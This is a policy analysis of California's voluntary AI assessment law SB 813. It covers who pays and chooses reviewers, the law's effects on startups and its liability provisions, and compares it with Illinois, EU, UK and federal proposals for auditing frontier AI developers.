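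The requirement that the engineers come from competing companies may stop one company from dominating, but it doesn't ensure that startups take part. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, so a working group with one engineer from each would meet the requirement even if it included no small companies. Both might prefer criteria that suit companies with large security and legal departments, even if they disagree about many other things.

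In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version of the bill that gave small companies a stronger role. It reserved one seat on a proposed standards commission for a business that develops or uses AI and employs fewer than 100 workers, and another for a business with more than 100. Small companies lost their seat when lawmakers removed the commission. Unlike the July version, the final law names "startups and other emerging technology companies" among the groups GovOps may consult. But GovOps has to consult only "as appropriate with any of" the groups listed, so it could consult universities and large developers and leave startups out.

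The criteria apply to reviewers, so they would affect startups indirectly. If GovOps required every IVO to have a facility secure enough to hold an unreleased frontier model, even an IVO that only assessed hiring software would have to build one, and its clients would pay for it. GovOps could avoid this by setting different requirements for different kinds of systems. A startup engineer in the working group would have a strong reason to suggest that.

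Too many meetings can also exclude small companies. The Department of Technology warned in August that consultations under SB 813 would probably overlap with those under SB 53 and tire out participants, according to an Assembly analysis on CalMatters. The department was discussing an earlier version of the bill, which had a separate commission in another agency. GovOps, which houses the department, now runs the IVO scheme, so the two can coordinate more easily. Still, a second series of meetings is a far greater burden for a company with five employees than for one with five thousand.

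GovOps's report to the Legislature on the working groups would be more useful if it listed who attended, how large their companies were and which proposals GovOps accepted. If most accepted proposals came from two or three large developers and raised costs for everyone else, critics would have good evidence of undue influence. Attendance alone wouldn't prove undue influence, since engineers from large companies may know the most about testing large models.

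### What customers might do with an assessment

A developer that gets a good assessment may find it easier to sell its product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that the reward for certification could simply be the trust of consumers, businesses that use AI and government purchasing officers. Fathom went further, arguing that AI companies verified by an IVO would "gain a market advantage over competitors." Fathom meant this as praise, but if it is right, companies that can't afford a review would be at a disadvantage.

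Fathom was writing about an earlier version of the bill. The final law creates no certificate or pass mark, so a developer can truthfully tell customers only that an organization designated by California assessed its model and reached a certain conclusion. That might still impress a customer who knows little about AI.

An assessment could be especially valuable to a company without a reputation. Suppose a hospital is choosing between an established developer and a startup. It thinks the established developer's system has a 90% chance of being safe and the startup's has 50%. As in the earlier example about selective publication, assume an IVO gives a low-risk rating to 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. Each developer buys one assessment, which it would publish whatever the result, and gets a low-risk rating.

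| Developer | Chance that the system is safe, before the rating | After a low-risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 90% | 96% |
| Startup | 50% | 75% |

The startup gains 25 percentage points and the established developer only 6, because the hospital already trusted the established developer. If the hospital buys only when it is at least 70% confident, the rating makes the startup eligible, while the established developer was already eligible without paying for an assessment. The startup has an extra cost, but without IVOs it might not have won the contract at any price. This is the argument that voluntary assessment helps new entrants.

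The case weakens once assessments become common. If nine out of ten developers can show one, the hospital can't easily tell whether the tenth hid a bad result or is a small company that couldn't afford the fee. It might therefore lower its estimate for every startup without an assessment. It might then reject any bid that lacks one to save itself trouble.

SB 813 wouldn't prevent this. Section 8898.4 says the chapter itself doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, but it doesn't limit what a customer may put in a contract. An insurer could likewise charge more to cover a company without an assessment, or refuse to cover it. State agencies could ask for assessments when they buy AI, if other rules allow it. A January 2026 draft would have required the proposed commission to keep in formal contact with state agencies that buy AI, but the final law doesn't include that requirement.

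A regulation can favor large suppliers by changing which suppliers customers choose, as happened under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites that used outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the European Union. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which increased the relative concentration of the market by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the category regulators had watched most closely.

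One plausible explanation is that websites kept the suppliers they trusted because they worried about being fined for a supplier's mistakes. A hospital worried about being sued over a startup's AI might likewise stay with a developer it trusts. But an IVO's assessment could give the hospital a reason to trust the startup, whereas the small suppliers to European websites had no widely recognized equivalent.

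The GDPR also seems to have affected new companies directly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. But the GDPR is compulsory, applies to most businesses that handle Europeans' personal data and carries heavy fines, so its effects are a much better guide to what might happen if California made AI reviews compulsory for companies of every size than to the effects of a scheme that startups can ignore.

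After the first IVOs open, purchasing documents and insurance applications will show whether assessments are becoming a requirement. Researchers could also compare similar startups with and without assessments. The framework would be helping entrants if assessed startups won more contracts from established rivals, but hurting them if the main change was that unassessed startups could no longer bid.

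### What an audit is worth in court

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers legal protection, a much larger benefit than customers' trust. Lawmakers weakened that protection in stages, according to the drafts and analyses on CalMatters.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except where the defendant acted intentionally |
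| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, but evidence can overturn the presumption |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| July 2026 through the enacted law | An audit that followed an appropriate standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the protection in the first version "near total immunity." It gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have held either the company or the AI's developer liable. An uncertified startup whose product caused the same accident would have had no such protection, so companies that couldn't afford certification would have been at a serious disadvantage.

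Under the May 2025 version, the family could have sued. The presumption protected only the developer, and the family could have challenged it with evidence that, for example, the developer had ignored failed tests. The company that ran the cars would have had no special protection.

The enacted law leaves the court to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. It may add little to what courts could already do. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. On that view, a developer could have told a jury about its audit even without SB 813. An injured person could use the audit too, particularly if the developer had learned from it about the problem that later caused the harm.

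The provision's wording is also unclear. It covers an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter," but nobody yet knows which standards an audit would have to follow. GovOps no longer has to write standards for AI systems, only to identify existing ones while it develops its criteria for IVOs. A court might also decide that "audit" means a check of the developer's controls, in which case the provision wouldn't cover an IVO's assessment of how dangerous a model is, even if the developer had paid for one.

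The provision may help startups in one respect, because it doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit. A small developer could perhaps hire a cheaper auditor, and the court could still consider the audit if it followed the right standard.

BSA feared that the provision would make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation." If a startup were sued, for example, the plaintiff's lawyer could ask its founder why her three largest competitors had their systems audited and she did not. SB 813 says that it doesn't create liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but the lawyer could present the missing audit alongside other evidence of carelessness. If juries found this persuasive, startups would have to buy audits to protect themselves, making the audits less voluntary in practice.

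Much of the answer will depend on whether judges let lawyers bring up a missing audit, and whether audited developers win more often in court or settle for less than similar developers without audits. Finding out may take years, since GovOps has until 2028 to publish its criteria.

### Who supported and opposed the bills

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the two laws, which some critics take as a sign that the laws favor them. Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that IVOs could "check the homework" of AI developers, according to the Senate's final floor analysis on CalMatters. Anthropic called SB 813 a simple but important step and wanted further work to require developers to have safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

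OpenAI announced its support on September 9, the day Newsom signed the bills. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that he would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, because it could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until Congress acts, he thought California could help establish how a national system should work. He added that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills it was now backing, but had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He didn't specify which bills.

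The main opponents were trade associations. In August 2025, the Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was immature and lacked comprehensive standards, strong rules for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources. It wanted international bodies to develop the standards and noted that one committee had already published more than 20 on AI. It also preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system. A year later, it made similar arguments against the final version of SB 813.

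TechNet said SB 813 would add to a patchwork of state rules, with Ohio and Connecticut pursuing similar but different schemes. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It warned that small and medium-sized businesses might lack the resources to deal with several overlapping audit systems, a concern similar to the critics' complaint about incumbents. Both groups were commenting on earlier versions of the bill. By August 30, the Senate's analysis listed only BSA as an opponent.

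Support from OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of regulatory capture, in which a law or agency ends up serving the companies it was supposed to control. The companies could have supported the law even if it didn't favor them. They already work with outside evaluators, so more such reviews would change little for them. They may also want safer AI, and a voluntary law requires very little of them.

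Established companies were also on both sides. In its 2025 letter, the Business Software Alliance listed Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce as members, along with OpenAI, which endorsed AB 1405 the following year. A trade association doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but it would be strange to count OpenAI's support as evidence that the law favors incumbents and ignore the opposition of a group with so many incumbent members.

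Companies' positions also don't always follow their apparent interests. The Chamber of Commerce and the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the March 2025 version of SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from most lawsuits. Large AI developers could have gained more from that version than from the one that became law. Consumer groups opposed the March version too, because of the immunity.

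The timing of OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence too. The legislature passed the final text ten days before the company publicly endorsed it, so the endorsement can't have shaped the wording. OpenAI could still have lobbied privately before the vote.

Some of the framework's supporters did not sell AI models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support for the June version from groups including Oakland Privacy, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Little Hoover Commission. In a June letter for the Omidyar Network, which funds and invests in technology projects, Deb (2026) praised the framework as voluntary and "market-based." These supporters may have misjudged the framework's effects, but they are unlikely to have backed it to protect OpenAI from startups.

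*OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026), published on the website Forkast, made a more specific accusation that OpenAI was using state laws to build a "regulatory moat," meaning rules so costly that smaller companies can't compete. The article mistakenly described SB 813 as making assessments mandatory. It also noted that OpenAI wants federal rules that cover only the leading labs and exempt startups.

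That exemption weakens the argument. A rule that applies to OpenAI but not to a ten-person startup raises only OpenAI's costs. The rule could still protect incumbents from a company approaching the leading group, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Lehane wrote that federal rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents," but a company trying to entrench itself would probably say the same.

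A record of who asked for which amendments would be better evidence than endorsements. The changes between drafts don't consistently favor large or small developers. Lawmakers removed the legal protection, which would have been most valuable to developers that could afford certification. They also removed the commission, which had a seat for a small business, and then added startups to the list of groups GovOps may consult. The Chamber of Commerce had criticized the commission, but the Senate's final floor analysis doesn't explain why lawmakers removed it. If letters or lobbying records showed that a large developer had asked them to drop the small-business seat, the case for capture would be much stronger.

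## Do other laws and proposals avoid these problems?

No law or proposal avoids all of these problems. Illinois will require large developers to be audited every year, but the developers hire the auditors. The European Union and Britain use experts who don't rely on repeat business from developers, but these experts need public money and access to developers' models. Some proposals in Congress would go further than any of these, but none has passed.

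| Design | Is review mandatory? | Who selects the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (law, no IVOs yet) | No | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Whoever the contract names | Whatever the contract allows |
| Illinois's SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Yes, every year for large developers | The developer | The developer | The developer and the state | A summary |
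| EU AI Act (law, powers in force) | Only if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | No general duty to publish |
| UK AI Security Institute (operating) | No | The institute tests models itself | The British government | The institute, and usually the developer | Whatever the institute releases |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Yes | Unclear, but only licensed IVOs qualify | Unclear | Unclear, but the developer must report hazards | The developer's own safety reports |
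| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | The federal government | Presumably the federal government | The federal government | Unclear |

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Like California's SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires them to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the revenue threshold as more than $500 million in the preceding year and the start date for audits as January 1, 2028.

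These audits check whether the company complies with the law, so they are closer to California's covered AI audit than to an IVO's assessment of how dangerous a model is, although DLA Piper (2026) describes them as audits of AI models and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* uses a similar phrase. The auditor will have a wide range of procedures to check because, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models.

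Illinois does more than California to limit secrecy. The state will have access to the audit reports and the public will get summaries, so the public will know that each large developer had an audit, and a developer can't simply hide a bad one. A developer could still dismiss an auditor whose early findings it disliked, and a summary can leave out a lot.

The law doesn't solve the payment problem, and could worsen it by making audits compulsory. A developer that expects a bad result can't skip the audit, so it may look for a lenient auditor. Gujarat's compulsory audits gave polluting plants the same motive.

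The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. If a thorough audit cost $1.5 million, skipping it and paying the first fine would cost less than the audit, but the maximum fine for a later violation would cost more.

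Illinois may also create much of the demand for audits that California's laws don't create. SB 53 imposes its fuller duties above the same $500 million threshold, so most developers subject to those duties will probably need an Illinois audit. DLA Piper found the two states' laws very similar apart from the audits, so a developer could ask one auditor to check its compliance with both. From 2029, the auditor would need California registration for the California part.

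California nearly adopted a similar system in 2024. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required an annual outside audit starting in 2026, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. The Attorney General could have requested the auditor's unredacted report. Under the 2026 laws, no state official has an equivalent right to an IVO's assessment.

### Deciding who is exempt

A compulsory review has fixed costs, which burden entrants most unless the law exempts them. Illinois bases its exemption on revenue. A startup with only $20 million in sales would owe no audit there, even if it had raised $3 billion and trained one of the world's most capable models. That model could be as dangerous as one from OpenAI.

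A threshold based on computing power could include this startup. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often set a high threshold for the computing used in training. For example, the July text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Depending on how regulators read this definition, a small company that made minor changes to someone else's huge model might count as a frontier developer.

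Newsom had a different objection to SB 1047. According to Xinhua, he said it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether companies used the model in high-risk settings. A law could instead require reviews for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. That would spare a startup making a harmless product, but it could miss a dangerous model that its developer hadn't yet released.

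OpenAI wants "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, so a developer's duties would depend on what its model can do. This approach best matches those duties to the danger, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full review. A short, cheap screening test could decide which models go further, but developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on it.

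Any threshold also gives companies just below it a reason not to grow past it. This is probably a small problem in Illinois, because even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of revenue at the threshold, and few companies would turn down growth to avoid that. If the threshold were $5 million, the same audit would cost 20% of revenue.

### Europe's 60 experts

The 60 experts whom Stan contrasted with METR form a scientific panel under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act. They advise the European Commission and can alert it to general-purpose models that may pose serious risks across the EU. They must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. These rules should make them less eager to please a developer, but the independence requirement also excludes many people who know these models well.

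The panel is not a European version of METR, however, because its members are advisers and don't inspect every new model before release. If they had investigated the Hugging Face attack, they would also have needed AI tools to read the enormous record. The Commission could have paid for those tools, so the panel wouldn't have depended on OpenAI's credits, but the tools would still have cost money.

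The Commission has the legal power that METR lacked. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate the models when that information isn't enough or when it is investigating serious risks. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluations, including members of the panel, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

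These powers suit an investigation better than a routine check. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model or publish each evaluation in full, and it protects trade secrets, so the public may learn little even when officials have full access.

Developers in Europe also choose and pay for some of their own reviewers, even though Europe has added a public investigator. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies that sign it to appoint independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

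### Britain's public evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government doing the tests itself. It is part of a government department, and its staff don't lose income if a developer dislikes their findings. It was started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and grew out of a taskforce that the government had given an initial £100 million. That sum is more than ten times GovOps's highest estimate of the annual cost of California's auditor registry, although the institute also does research.

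The institute has published results that developers didn't control. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

But the institute has relied on agreements with developers for early access to their models, not a legal power to demand it. So public funding doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, a pressure that also affected METR's report on OpenAI.

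A public evaluator competes with AI companies for staff and can seldom match their salaries. It can also come under political pressure, because a government that wants to attract AI investment might prefer mild findings. The government can cut the evaluator's budget more easily than a single client could ruin a private reviewer that has many clients.

California could hire its own testers, but it would then have to either test only the most capable models or spend much more. A small public team might do better to repeat a sample of IVOs' tests, which would cost less and still give IVOs a reason to be careful.

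### IVOs in federal bills

The idea of IVOs has spread to Congress, in a stricter form than California's. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to undergo audits by IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, if an IVO found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a $1 million penalty. California's SB 813 imposes no such duty on either the IVO or the developer.

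If developers choose their IVOs, the duty to report gives them another reason to prefer one that finds little. A license that CAISI could take away would give IVOs a reason to be thorough, provided that CAISI checked their work. Industry critics objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data that developers would have to share.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends federal IVOs as "an independent crash test of the products themselves." CAISI would work with other agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 813 lets IVOs use different methods and has no common pass mark, so an IVO could attract clients by setting a lower bar. A shared limit on risk would prevent this, though an IVO could still run easier tests. The crash-test comparison also probably makes the task sound simpler than it is, since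 engineers have had decades to agree on how to crash-test cars.

The draft has not become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill from the summer's committee votes had reached the House floor. By December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, and the Great American AI Act wasn't among them:

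- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, would rely on IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on IVOs, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

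All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so California's framework could continue alongside any of them. However, the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats.

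The SAFE AI Act comes closest to ending client-pays review. Government evaluators would test models before a developer released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The developer couldn't replace an evaluator it disliked or limit the review to biological risks. But the government would need enough experts to work inside several companies at once. A shortage could delay releases, and a delay would hurt a startup with one product more than a developer with ten. Most of the draft's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

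Evaluators inside a company would see much more than the public does, but they might not be able to publish it. The federal government might have its own reasons for secrecy, such as national security. The SAFE AI Act could solve the problem of payment and still leave citizens about as poorly informed as a confidential IVO assessment would.

To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, public evaluators also need internal figures that no test of a finished model can provide. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would let federal evaluators request such figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. METR got similar data at Anthropic only because the company agreed.

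Many advocacy groups want Congress to go beyond voluntary review. In a September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause wrote that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently." They also wanted the government to set safety standards and let states add stricter ones. The letter doesn't specify who should pay the auditors, so a system like Illinois's might satisfy the demand for audits while still having companies pay their own auditors.

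### The White House accord

The largest developers may hire outside auditors long before California designates an IVO. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord on September 29, 2026, and the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on its first deadlines on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company has until the end of the year to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

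The accord also relies on client-pays review, because the companies hire their own auditors. It is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and missing a deadline carries no penalty. Its advantage is speed, since the companies have until the end of 2026 to hire their auditors, while GovOps has until the start of 2028 just to write its criteria.

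That could affect California, because six very large companies may already have contracts that settle what an auditor can see and publish by the time GovOps convenes its working groups. GovOps must consider existing standards and may be tempted to treat these contracts as normal practice. The six companies could also take up much of the few qualified auditors' time, leaving startups to wait.

### Paying reviewers from a common fund

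Developers could still fund reviews without each paying its own evaluator. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews, with pooled or public funding. A developer couldn't hide its bad results if evaluators controlled publication, and evaluators paid from a shared fund would depend less on any one client.

Pooling could also help startups. Suppose ten developers each need a $400,000 review and contribute to a fund in proportion to their revenue.

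| Developer | Annual revenue | Contribution to the fund | Cost of buying its own review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | $20 billion | $3.63 million | $400,000 |
| Medium developer | $2 billion | $363,000 | $400,000 |
| Each of eight startups | $5 million | About $900 | $400,000 |

The startups save almost the whole cost, but the largest developer pays nine times what its own review would cost, so it will be tempted to leave if the fund is voluntary. If it does, the medium developer's share rises to about $3.5 million, so it leaves too, and the startups are back to paying $400,000 each. A fund like this needs either a legal duty to contribute or large developers willing to subsidize small ones. SB 813 doesn't give GovOps the power to impose a levy, so the Legislature would have to create one.

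Pooled money doesn't solve the problem if developers still choose their reviewers, because an IVO paid by the fund would still want developers to pick it. Someone else has to assign the reviewers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If one of three IVOs is lenient, a developer that can choose can get the lenient one every time, while random assignment reduces the chance to one in three.

Assigning reviewers also has drawbacks. A team that specializes in biological risks might get a model whose main danger is hacking, and a reviewer who already knows a developer's systems might be replaced by one who doesn't. Developers could reasonably object to showing an unreleased model to a reviewer they don't trust with their secrets. A public body could reduce these problems by choosing at random from a short list of suitable IVOs. But assignment can hardly work while review is voluntary, because a developer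 that gets a strict reviewer can cancel.

Who runs the fund also matters. If the contributing companies control its board, a reviewer may fear losing all of its clients at once instead of just one. Public funding avoids this problem but makes reviewers dependent on the next state budget.

Anthropic has an interest in this proposal. Customers and regulators would trust praise more if it came from a reviewer Anthropic hadn't paid, and public funding would spare the company some of the cost. But a fund that charged developers based on revenue would cost Anthropic far more than most, so the proposal isn't purely self-serving.

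Letting evaluators publish their own reviews also has limits. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November assessment. A rule requiring publication would be much more effective if it also specified who may redact the reviews and on what grounds.

### What California might do next

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, supports letting developers design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem." On this view, SB 813 and AB 1405 are useful first steps, because the state can't verify much without competent reviewers. But the report's summary doesn't favor a particular way of choosing or paying them.

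One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These job changes illustrate how few people have this expertise and how often they move between developers, government and research, but they don't discredit the report.

In December, California lawmakers proposed a much stronger measure, the Assure Act. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency. *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes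 a Wall Street Journal report, notes that the bill is newly introduced and that the reported text has no cost estimates.

That summary doesn't mention who would choose or pay the auditors, or whether anyone outside the company would read their findings. Putting auditors inside a company doesn't by itself change who pays them or what the public learns, so it is unclear whether the Assure Act would change either. Working inside the company should give auditors better access, since they could watch a training run as it happened instead of asking for records months later. But people who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do, especially if the developer also pays them.

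Under SB 813, a developer can ignore a bad assessment. But if an auditor's warning could lead the state to halt a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer would have a far stronger motive to influence the auditor. The Assure Act would then need stricter independence rules than SB 813 has.

Lawmakers introduced related bills when the new session opened on December 7. One, from Senator Josh Becker, would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The public would learn more about developers' work, but from the developers rather than from a reviewer.

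Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also has a bill that would require continuous oversight of AI development by outside evaluators "established under a previous bill." The evaluators are probably SB 813's IVOs, and the measure may be the Assure Act, although Focal News doesn't use that name. If the bill passed, the developers it covered could no longer decline a review. Lawmakers could use a size threshold to exempt startups, but they would then have to decide how to treat a small company with a very dangerous model.
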